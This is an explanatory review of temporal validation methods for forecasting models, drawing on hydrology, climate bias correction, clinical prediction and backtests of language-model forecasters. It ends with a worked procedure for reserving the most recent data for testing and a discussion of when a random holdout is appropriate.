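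The team looked for such parameters in 86 Australian catchments with five models, giving 430 combinations. In each catchment, they treated the driest seven consecutive years as the dry period and all other years as the non-dry period. They then used a program to search for the best available trade-offs between the scores in the two periods. They measured performance with the Kling–Gupta efficiency, on which 1 is also a perfect score.

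On the Rocky River in South Australia, a model called IHACRES scored 0.84 in the non-dry years it was fitted on and 0.58 in the dry years. When fitted on the dry years, it scored 0.83 there and 0.62 in the non-dry years. The search found parameters that scored above 0.8 in both periods, so the lower scores don't show that the model is unable to adapt.

Such cases were common. With a pass mark of 0.7 in both periods, 282 of the 430 combinations failed the differential test, but 155 of those had parameters that would have passed. With a pass mark of 0.8, 347 failed, and 120 of those had suitable parameters. No model could meet the lower standard in 12 catchments or the higher one in 30. Those catchments tended to be drier and to have lost more of their flow in the drought.

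This shows that the equations are often better than the test suggests, but that is little reassurance to a forecaster. The search used flows from the drought itself, so it showed that good parameters existed, but not that anyone could have identified them beforehand. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge this and do not propose their search as a way of fitting models. A forecast depends on both the equations and the fitting method, and the differential test correctly showed that this combination failed.

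Some changes to fitting can help without using data from the later period. Fowler and colleagues describe an experiment by Hartmann and Bárdossy on a German catchment, where fitting to yearly as well as daily flows cut the error in yearly flow from 30% to 10%. More complex equations do not clearly help. In 1996, *Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models* applied Klemeš's scheme to three models of differing complexity in Zimbabwe, and Fowler and colleagues cite it as evidence that complexity does not improve predictions after a change in climate.

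Hydrologists usually run the differential test first and then refit the model on the whole record, hoping that the more varied data will improve it. In *“Naïve” inclusion of diverse climates in calibration is not sufficient*, Trotter, Saft and colleagues (2021) tested whether including a drought in the fitting data helps. They fitted five models to data from 155 catchments in the state of Victoria, first using only the years before the Millennium drought of 1997–2009 and then including the drought years.

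The refitted models had an unfair advantage in simulating the drought because their fitting data included it, but they hardly improved. The median efficiency during the drought rose by an average of 0.012, which closed only 1.9% of the gap to models fitted on the drought alone, and the models still simulated too much water. This happened even though the drought made up 29% of the fitting years on average and the fitting method gave extra weight to low flows.

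The drought also shifted the relation between rainfall and flow in two-thirds of the catchments, and only half of those had recovered a decade later. If the same rain produces less flow than before, one fixed set of parameters may be unable to match both periods. Short dry spells earlier in the record had not been enough to make the models reliable under this change, so a test on those spells could have given false reassurance.

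### Testing without refitting

All of these tests require fitting the model many times. That is impractical for a large model that experts adjust by hand, and impossible for one whose parameters come from physical measurements. In *Technical Note*, Nicolle, Andréassian and colleagues (2021) propose a test that needs only one simulation of at least 20 years.

1. For each year, divide the simulated flow by the observed flow and subtract 1. A result of 0.1 means that the simulation was 10% too high.
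2. Plot these yearly errors against the year's temperature, its rainfall, and its humidity index, which is rainfall divided by potential evaporation.
3. Check whether the errors rise or fall with any of the three.

If a model simulates too much water in dry years and too little in wet ones, it will probably simulate too much in a drier future. A total over the whole record would hide these opposite errors.

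Nicolle and colleagues ran GR4J on 21 French catchments with flow records from 1974 to 2020. They found much the same slopes between error and climate as Coron's test of all pairs of decades, with far less computation. Their method tests the model on the same years used to fit it, but one year has little influence on parameters fitted to several decades. They confirmed this by leaving out one year at a time, and found that the method does not work for records shorter than 20 years.

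Like Klemeš, they regard passing as necessary but not sufficient. A real dependence of error on rainfall can easily go undetected in a short record. With 47 years, the correlation between the two has to exceed about 0.29 to be significant at the 5% level, and with 20 years, about 0.44. Yearly errors may also fail to reveal changes that build up over a long drought, such as those in Victoria, because one dry year between wet ones affects a catchment differently from ten in a row.

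### Climate simulations that keep their own calendar

River models take as input the rainfall that actually fell, so their simulated 1998 corresponds to the real 1998. Most simulations of future climate use free-running models, which take as input only outside influences, such as greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions. These models generate their own weather, El Niños and slow ocean cycles, so their simulated 1998 is not expected to match the real one.

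Climate models often have persistent errors. Before using one to plan a reservoir, researchers usually estimate its error over a past period and subtract it, a step called bias correction. Many then check the correction on a held-out period. *Cross-validation of bias-corrected climate simulations is misleading* (Maraun and Widmann, 2018) uses a few lines of algebra to show that this check can mislead.

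Let x be the simulated average and y the observed one, in the fitting period and the test period. The estimated bias is

B = x_fit − y_fit

The corrected simulation for the test period is x_test − B, so the error left over is

(x_test − B) − y_test = (x_test − x_fit) − (y_test − y_fit)

The error left after bias correction is the simulated change minus the observed change. Suppose the real average temperature was 10.0 °C in the fitting period and 10.4 °C in the test period, and a model gives 13.0 °C and 13.7 °C. The correction subtracts 3.0 °C from the model's test value and leaves 10.7 °C, which is 0.3 °C too warm because the model warmed by 0.7 °C when the real warming was 0.4 °C. A model that began 30 °C too warm and warmed by the same 0.7 °C would leave the same error, because the correction removes the original bias. For rainfall, researchers usually correct by a ratio, so the remaining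 error is the simulated relative change divided by the observed one.

Over a few decades, much of the difference between the observed and simulated changes comes from natural variability. The real ocean may have been in a warm phase while the simulated one was in a cool phase, and this mismatch is not a model error. Maraun and Widmann illustrate the consequences with summer rainfall from the climate model EC-EARTH. They corrected the rainfall using data from 1956–1980 and tested the correction on 1981–2005.

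| Simulated rainfall from | Corrected to match | Sensible? | Rainfall changes | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Børgefjell, Norway | the same place | yes | similar | passes |
| Bodø, Norway | the same place | yes | simulated rose, observed fell | fails |
| Near Maputo, Mozambique | forest on the Norwegian–Finnish border | no | similar | passes |
| Amazon delta | northern Portugal | no | simulated rose, observed fell | fails |

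The correction passed because rainfall in Mozambique and Lapland happened to change by similar proportions, although the two are unrelated. The Bodø case is less certain because it depends on the assumption that the observed fall was natural and not a greenhouse-gas response that the model missed.

These examples show that wrong verdicts are possible, but not how common they are. For a rough estimate, suppose natural variability gives every 25-year average temperature, real or simulated, a standard deviation of 0.15 °C. The leftover error combines four such averages, so its standard deviation is 0.30 °C. If an analyst accepts any correction that leaves an error below 0.3 °C, a model with exactly the right response to greenhouse gases would pass 68% of the time, and one that exaggerated the warming between the two periods by 0.3 °C would pass 48% of the time.

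Swapping the two periods and averaging the errors makes the test less informative, because the average is zero for every model, good or bad. For example, if a correction fitted on the early half leaves an error of +0.3 °C in the late half, one fitted on the late half leaves −0.3 °C in the early half. Maraun and Widmann show that the average is also zero with any number of equally long blocks.

### How far the objection reaches

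The algebra holds for any forecast with a constant correction, but the conclusion holds only for free-running simulations. A weather or seasonal forecast starts from observed conditions and is supposed to follow what happens next, so a predicted change that doesn't occur is a forecast error, and a holdout should count it. Maraun and Widmann explicitly exempt such forecasts, along with regional models that receive observed large-scale weather. The river models above are also exempt as long as their input is observed rainfall.

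Even for free-running simulations, the size of the problem depends on the region and the quantity being tested. In the tropics, most natural variability comes from El Niño and similar swings that last a few years, so a few decades may be enough to average them out, but at middle latitudes important cycles last several decades. Variability is also a bigger problem for rainfall than for temperature, and for extremes than for averages.

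In a published review, *Interactive comment on “Cross-validation of bias-corrected climate simulations is misleading”*, McGinnis (2018) noted that the draft went slightly too far in calling the result purely random, because the real difference between the simulated and true responses still has some influence, as the pass rates of 68% and 48% illustrate. Maraun and Widmann changed the wording to "mostly" in *Response to Reviewer Comments*.

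In *Review of Manuscript hess-2018-151*, Ehret accepted the algebra but found the examples exaggerated and questioned how well they applied to normal cases. Maraun and Widmann replied that the Norwegian examples were realistic, which is fair, since only the other two examples match places on different continents. Ehret also asked how anyone can judge a correction for the future without an agreed way to judge it in the past. They conceded that this question is entirely open.

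Grillakis (2018), in another *Interactive comment* on the paper, proposed keeping the holdout but fitting the correction on odd years and testing it on even ones. With a long enough record, both sets would then contain the same slow cycles. In their published reply, Maraun and Widmann agreed that the slow cycles would cancel but thought that year-to-year randomness might still dominate.

Splitting the record into odd and even years has a more serious problem. The two sets have almost the same average climate, so the simulated and observed changes between them are both close to zero apart from noise. The split removes the warming trend along with the slow cycles. As with a random holdout, a model that warms twice as fast as the world would pass as easily as an accurate one.

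Grillakis made a stronger point about the models' own variability. A model whose slow cycles are too weak or too strong has a real fault, which a good test should reveal. But a record with only one or two such cycles gives little evidence about their usual strength.

### Standing in for a climate nobody has seen

Maraun and Widmann recommend judging a corrected simulation by features that the correction did not adjust. If researchers have corrected only the average rainfall, for example, they can check whether simulated dry spells last as long as real ones and whether storms arrive from the right direction. A model that reproduces these features for the right physical reasons deserves more trust in a new climate. But judging this takes expertise, and it does not produce an error estimate or a coverage rate.

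Comparing distributions instead of individual days helps with part of the problem. Erhardt, Czado and Thorarinsdottir (2017), in *Evaluation of time series models under non-stationarity*, score each observation against all the values the model produced in a window around that date, short enough for the climate to be roughly constant. A model then isn't penalized for simulating storms on the wrong days. But it could still score badly for simulating a warm decade when the real one was cool, so the method doesn't remove the slow variability that concerns Maraun and Widmann.

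A test in a warmer place can substitute for a test in a warmer period. Coron and colleagues mention that Singh and others tested parameters in catchments from warmer zones. But places differ in soil, vegetation and rock as well as climate. In the French tests, moving to another catchment worsened results far more than moving to another period, so a failure in a warmer catchment might not be caused by the warmth.

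Climate scientists can also test one climate model against another model's simulated future, treating that future as if it were the truth. They often call this a perfect-model or pseudo-reality test, and it takes four steps.

1. Choose model A and treat its simulation as the real world.
2. Correct model B using only A's "past", say 1981–2010.
3. Apply the correction to B's simulation of 2071–2100 and compare the result with A's.
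4. Repeat with other models in the role of the real world.

The test period can be far warmer than any year on record, and the researchers know the outcome without waiting. They can also run each model several times and average the results to reduce natural variability. In the example above, ten runs of each model would cut the standard deviation of the leftover error from 0.30 °C to about 0.09 °C. Rackow and colleagues used a related idea to test AI weather models on a simulated 2049.

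For a constant correction, however, the remaining error is still one change minus another, here B's warming minus A's, so the test measures how much the models disagree about the future rather than how good the correction is. The test is more useful for comparing a constant correction with a more elaborate one, such as a method that adjusts hot and cold days separately. It also suits statistical models that estimate local weather from large-scale patterns. Researchers can fit these on one climate model's past and test them on the same model's future, so disagreement between climate models doesn't affect the result.

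The pretend-truth test can also check calibration. Researchers build a 90% interval for future warming from all the models but one, see whether it contains the omitted model's warming, and repeat this for each model. With 20 models, calibrated intervals should contain about 18 of the outcomes. But they would contain 16 or fewer about 13% of the time by chance, and 16 is also the number to expect if true coverage were only 80%. The evidence is even weaker in practice because many climate models share code and assumptions, so the 20 trials are not independent.

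The models' shared assumptions also limit what a test against a pretend truth can detect. If every model leaves out a process that matters in a warmer world, the pretend truth leaves it out too, and intervals that pass the test may still miss the real outcome.

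## How to reserve and use the most recent period

An analyst can use the newest data to fit models, choose between them, recalibrate the chosen one, or test it. Cases used for any of the first three purposes can't also provide an untouched test, and cases kept for the test can't improve the forecasts until the test is over. This hardly matters with a million cases a year, but with a few hundred the analyst has to choose between these uses.

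### Is a temporal holdout worth its cost?

In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) advise against splitting data by time when researchers first develop a medical model, calling such a split "rarely useful". A model fitted on the older years may reflect outdated patients and care. If researchers fit it on the newer years instead, they can only test how well it would have worked in the past. Either way, they have less data for fitting the model and can't study how risk changed over the whole record.

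Collins and colleagues object to random holdouts too, and prefer bootstrapping. The analyst draws a sample with replacement, the same size as the original data, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then repeats every model-building step on this sample and scores the resulting model on both the sample and the original data. The score on the sample is usually better because of overfitting. The average difference over about 500 repetitions estimates how much overfitting inflates the score, and the analyst subtracts it from the score of a model fitted on all the original data.

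The comparison of methods used datasets of various sizes drawn from the records of 20,207 trauma patients. With 200 patients, a 70:30 split leaves 140 for fitting and 60 for testing. The c-statistics from such small splits varied widely and were too low on average, while bootstrapping gave the most accurate estimates.

Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, reviewed 70 guidance papers and found similar advice against splitting data. They also report a rule of thumb that a test needs at least 100 events and 100 non-events. If a hospital treats 100 patients a year and 6.6% have complications, it would take about 15 years to record 100 complications.

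*Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* describes testing on the latest data as a way to get a realistic estimate of future performance. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) recommends checking for drift before splitting data at random, or at least testing on the most recent cases.

Collins and colleagues are right about small datasets, but bootstrapping can't replace a temporal test. Every bootstrap sample mixes all the years, so in the hospital example bootstrapping would give an observed-to-expected ratio of about 1, just as a random holdout does. Collins and colleagues do recommend checking whether performance changed during the study period, and testing the finished model on new patients in later studies. How much harm the wait does depends on how soon someone does those studies. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues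 (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, note that EuroSCORE II appeared some 13 years after the original.

### Testing first, then refitting

The usual reply to Collins and colleagues is that the loss of data is temporary. After testing on years 9 and 10, the hospital's analyst refits the model on all ten years, so the final model uses the newest data.

But the hospital then uses a model that nobody has tested. The analyst tested a procedure, which was to take all the data up to a certain date, build the model in a certain way, and forecast the next two years. Collins and colleagues note that bootstrapping also evaluates a procedure. Jenkins and colleagues, including Collins, extend the idea to models that update with every new case. Only one new case is available to test each version of such a model, so they propose validating the updating system as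 a whole.

A good result is therefore evidence for the procedure at that cut-off date. It doesn't show that the refitted coefficients are right, or that the recent records used in the refit were free of corruption. The analyst can look for such faults by running both models on the same patients and investigating any large differences between their forecasts.

How closely the refitted model's error matches the holdout error also depends on the fitting window. Jenkins and colleagues observe that a model fitted during a steady trend is calibrated to the middle of its window. Refitting on a longer window therefore raised the hospital's error from 2.0 points to 2.4. If the window's length is fixed and the trend continues, the error stays the same.

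In temporal recalibration, which Collins and colleagues suggest as an option, the analyst estimates the effects of the inputs from the whole record but sets the baseline risk from a recent window. If the hospital uses the last two years to set the baseline, its forecasts are 0.8 points too high both in the test and in later use.

A short window makes the baseline noisier. The standard error of its rate is about 0.56 percentage points with two years of data, compared with 0.27 with all ten. The short window is still worth using for a hospital with 1,000 patients a year, but with fewer than about 45 a year, the extra noise would outweigh the benefit of using only recent data.

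### Why random validation can help

Some models need held-out data before the final test. Developers of neural networks, for example, usually track the error on a validation set during training and keep the version with the lowest error. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, studied how to choose this set, using 11 types of model and the eight *TabReD* datasets. They always tested on the latest data and changed only how they divided the earlier data into fitting and validation sets.

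The original *TabReD* method validates on the most recent data before the test period. Choosing the validation cases at random instead improved test scores by an average of 2.17%, with gains for all 11 models.

The original method seems to score lower mostly because it keeps the newest available cases out of the fitting data. In a controlled comparison of three models, Cai and Ye kept the validation and test sets the same and moved the fitting data closer to the test period. Scores improved by an average of 1.62%. In a separate comparison, they made the time between fitting and validation more like the time between fitting and testing, which improved scores by 0.59%.

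They then designed a time-ordered method that fits on the newest data and validates on older data. It gained 2.18%, so the benefit doesn't depend on random selection. Random validation also raised the standard deviation of the scores by an average of 154%, compared with 17% for their method. A few models account for much of that difference, including LightGBM (+616%) and XGBoost (+456%). For three of the neural networks, random validation was more stable than their method.

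Cai and Ye used random cases only to choose a model and later cases to evaluate it, so their result does not support using random test sets. The random validation score could still have been too optimistic as an estimate of future error. Their result suggests that the newest data are often more valuable for fitting a model than for choosing one. They scored the models by AUC and root mean squared error, so whether calibration improves in the same way is an open question.

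### Corrections fitted on the block before the test

The newest data can also be used to recalibrate a model. In *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data*, Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues (2025) tested this on 15 assays, laboratory tests that each measure one property of a chemical compound. The assays came from a pharmaceutical company's internal records and covered 5,082 to 92,161 compounds each. The researchers split each assay's data by date into five blocks of roughly equal size. They fitted models on the first one, two or three blocks, used the next block for model selection and recalibration, and tested on the block after that.

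Seven assays measured activity against the target of a particular drug project. Their data shifted the most, both in the types of compound tested and in the share with the desired result, probably because chemists worked through one family of compounds and then moved to another. That share tended to rise in two of these assays and fall in two others. The other eight assays measured general properties, such as solubility and toxicity, for many projects. Their share of desirable compounds changed little, and the types of compound changed only moderately. So the shifts in these data were mixed and more irregular than a steady long-term drift.

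The researchers tried two corrections, Platt scaling and a method built on isotonic regression, on an ensemble of 25 neural networks fitted on three blocks. Recalibration helped in four of the seven project assays and four of the eight general ones. The benefit tended to shrink as the compounds in the test block became less like those in the correction block, which fits Liu's finding that some corrections made advertising forecasts worse. A correction block needs to resemble the period being forecast, and even a recent block may not.

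The design may have put the corrections at a disadvantage. The same block had already been used to choose the models' settings and decide when to stop training, so the models may have looked better calibrated on it than on new compounds.

The results also varied between cut-off dates. Only four of the 15 assays had a method that stayed among the best calibrated at all three dates. An analyst who picked a method from a single test would often have picked one that did worse in another period.

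### A procedure

1. Choose the test horizon to match the use. If the hospital will refit every two years, test forecasts for the next two years.
2. At each cut-off date, fit only on outcomes that had already occurred.
3. Repeat the test from several cut-off dates, using the same rules each time.
4. Report the signed error for each period separately.
5. Score simple forecasts on the same cases, such as the latest observed rate and a straight-line trend.
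6. Score the model on a random holdout from the fitting years as well.
7. Refit on all the data, then save the new model's forecasts and check them as outcomes arrive.

The right horizon depends on how fast the data change. In *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, a classifier predicted which of two records from the same hard drive came first. Its AUC was 0.525, close to guessing, for records a month apart, but 0.734 for records three to six months apart. A test one month ahead would therefore reveal little about a model that must work for half a year. If future years may differ from anything recent, the analyst can add a test on a period with different conditions.

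The second step often requires a gap between the fitting cases and the cut-off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses such a gap in a model of homelessness service use and reports results for 18 successive cut-off dates. For the cut-off of 1 January 2019, the latest outcomes used for fitting covered the 12 months ending on that day.

With long outcomes the gap becomes a serious limitation. To test a model of ten-year risk from a cut-off of January 2010, the analyst can fit it only on people who entered the study by January 2000. The outcomes for people who enter at the cut-off arrive in January 2020, so the result describes a model built on people who entered at least 20 years earlier. (Survival models can also use people with shorter follow-up, which eases the problem.)

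The table below shows the results of the next three steps in the hospital example. The last three columns show each forecast's error in percentage points, where a plus sign means the forecast was too high.

| Fitted through | Forecast years | Observed rate | Average of all past years | Rate in last two years | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | 5–6 | 8.2% | +1.2 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Year 6 | 7–8 | 7.4% | +1.6 | +0.8 | 0 |
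| Year 8 | 9–10 | 6.6% | +2.0 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Year 10 | 11–12, if the fall continues | 5.8% | +2.4 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Year 10 | 11–12, if the fall stops | 6.4% | +1.8 | +0.2 | −0.6 |

The errors in the first column all have the same sign and grow steadily, which a single average would hide. The simple forecasts show that the hospital could do much better without any new inputs. The straight-line forecast is perfect in all three tests, but it would do worse than a forecast that repeats the latest rate if the trend stopped.

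Simple benchmarks can also show how little a complicated model adds. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* describes forecasts of sepsis in intensive care that reached an AUC of 0.761 on new patients using only the number of hours since admission and the number of recent measurements. Adding the clinical values raised the AUC to just 0.779.

The random holdout in step 6 helps separate overfitting from drift. Suppose the calibration slope is 0.85 on random cases from the fitting years and 0.60 on later cases. The random cases come from the same period as the fitting data, so their slope is probably below the ideal of 1 because of overfitting or a poorly specified model. The further drop to 0.60 must have another explanation, such as drift or a different mix of patients. When data are scarce, bootstrapping can replace the random holdout, so that every case from the fitting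 years can be used to fit the model.

### One period is one sample of drift

A large test set can give a false sense of precision, because every case in a period shares that period's conditions. Suppose the complication rate in each period differs from its long-run path by a random amount with a standard deviation of τ. With K test periods, n patients in each and a complication rate of p, the variance of the average calibration error is

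τ²/K + p(1 − p)/(K × n)

Adding patients to each period shrinks only the second term. The values in the table are for p = 6.6% and τ = 1 percentage point, assuming independent periods.

| Test data | Standard deviation of the average error |
|---|---|
| 1 period of 1,000 patients | 1.27 points |
| 1 period of 10,000 patients | 1.03 points |
| 1 period of 1,000,000 patients | 1.00 points |
| 5 periods of 1,000 patients | 0.57 points |

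Five thousand patients from five periods are more informative here than a million from one. An ordinary confidence interval for the million patients would be only about 0.05 points either side of the estimate, because it leaves out the variation between periods (τ). A single period also can't show whether the error is growing.

Neighbouring periods are usually not independent. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) treats changes between periods as random disturbances that are correlated over time. If the correlation between neighbouring periods is 0.5 and halves with each further step, the last figure in the table rises from 0.57 to 0.75 points.

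Rows within a period can also depend on one another. The test data in *Split the Labor* had 69,070 rows but only 11,928 separate cases, so its protocol calls for computing intervals by resampling whole cases. These intervals account for repeated rows but not for the chance that the test window was unusual.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe how one event can distort a forecasting contest. Many questions about US politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election. A forecaster who treated one result as certain had a roughly even chance of an excellent score, and so was more likely to come first than a calibrated rival. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, and moving the forecast dates as well as the outcome dates, so that one election affects only one test.

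### Leaks across a date cut-off

Splitting by date doesn't guarantee that the test cases are new. In *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, 95% of hard drives had records both before and after the cut-off. To measure the effect of this overlap, the study scored the same later records with two models. One was fitted to data that included earlier records from the test drives, and the other to the same number of records from other drives only. The overlap raised the AUC by 0.041 for drives and 0.043 for mortgages.

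Leaving a gap between the fitting and test data reduced these advantages to 0.019 and 0.032. The advantage for drives could then be due to chance, but the advantage for mortgages remained.

As with a clinic's returning patients, this overlap is a leak only if people will use the model on new drives or loans.

Reusing the test period causes another leak. Suppose the hospital's analyst finds a ratio of 0.77 in years 9 and 10, multiplies every forecast by 0.77, and tests again on the same years. The ratio is now 1.00 because the correction was fitted to those years. If complications keep falling and the hospital uses the corrected model in years 11 and 12, the ratio will be 0.88. Fitting the correction on year 9 and testing it on year 10 would have given 0.94, which would at least have shown that the forecasts were still too high.

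Less obvious choices have the same effect. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns that choosing between saved versions of a model by their performance on the test period tunes the model to that period. Collins and colleagues warn against trying different time periods until one gives a good result. The analyst should therefore fix the cut-off dates, the model-building steps and the measures before looking at any test outcomes.

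### Language models trained on later text

A date cut-off is especially hard to enforce for large language models. Researchers often test how well these models forecast by asking them to predict past events as if from an earlier date, but a model's training text may already describe the outcome.

Paleka and colleagues identify several other leaks in these tests, one of which is that the choice of questions can give away the answers. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher in 2025 could include that question only because she had died, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A model that knows the date of the test can therefore work out the answer. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another were easy to answer in a similar way.

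Search tools can also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, and still got pages about US politics, an association that arose from the 2021 attack on the Capitol. A model may also know about events after its published training cut-off. A version of GPT-4o had a stated cut-off of October 2023, but when a prompt said its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date of that month's meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. It might have guessed, because the possible visit was already in the news. The model's release date is a safer limit, provided nobody has since updated its instructions.

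Telling the model to ignore what happened later doesn't solve the problem. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), language models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge was available at a given date.

A common check for memorised answers compares scores on questions from before and after the training cut-off. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, found that this check can raise false alarms. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cut-off, so memorised outcomes could not have helped. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, probably because a model knows more about events near its cut-off and its knowledge becomes outdated over time. They also proved that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate this effect from memorised answers, however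 many questions there are.

Researchers therefore need a comparison from outside the test. One option is a reliable cut-off date. Error should rise gradually as a model's knowledge ages, but jump at the cut-off if the model has memorised earlier outcomes. Another option is a second model that can't have memorised the outcomes but whose knowledge ages in the same way. Zhang and Stadie used the first approach and found a jump for GPT-5.5 on forecasting questions at its December 2025 cut-off. They found no clear jumps on such questions for the other models they tested, but could have missed small ones. They also found jumps for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at those models' cut-offs on dated programming problems, where earlier work had already documented leaks.

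Even a partial leak can matter. If leaked information moves a forecast halfway from its original value to the true outcome, the error halves. Because the Brier score squares the error, the forecast gets 75% of the improvement on that question that knowing the answer would give.

### When a random holdout is right

Some models aren't meant to forecast. Google's Meridian software, for example, estimates how much advertising contributed to a result such as sales. Google's *Holdout observations (train and test split)* recommends holding out about the same number of observations from each region and each time period, and advises against holding out a long block at the end of the record.

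This is because Meridian estimates the level of trends and seasons at a series of dates, called knots, and needs data near each one. If the holdout removes all the data around a knot, the estimate there depends mostly on the user's initial assumptions. A poor forecast for the missing block would be weak evidence about how well the model had measured the effect of past advertising. Google acknowledges that a good score on a balanced holdout doesn't prove that the estimated effect is right, but such a score does help users compare versions of the model.

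Google also says that users can estimate the effect of future advertising because Meridian assumes that the effect stays the same over time. A balanced holdout can't test this. A company that uses the model to plan next year's budget relies on that assumption, and could test it by running a new advertising experiment and comparing the result with the model's estimate.

A random holdout is also right when the cases to be predicted come from the same years as the fitting data. Suppose staff classify 10,000 claims chosen at random from an insurer's archive of a million, and a model classifies the rest. A random holdout from the 10,000 gives a fair estimate of the model's error on the whole archive, no matter how much the claims changed over the years. But if the insurer wants a total for each year, it has to check calibration year by year, because errors that cancel across the archive could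 distort the trend.
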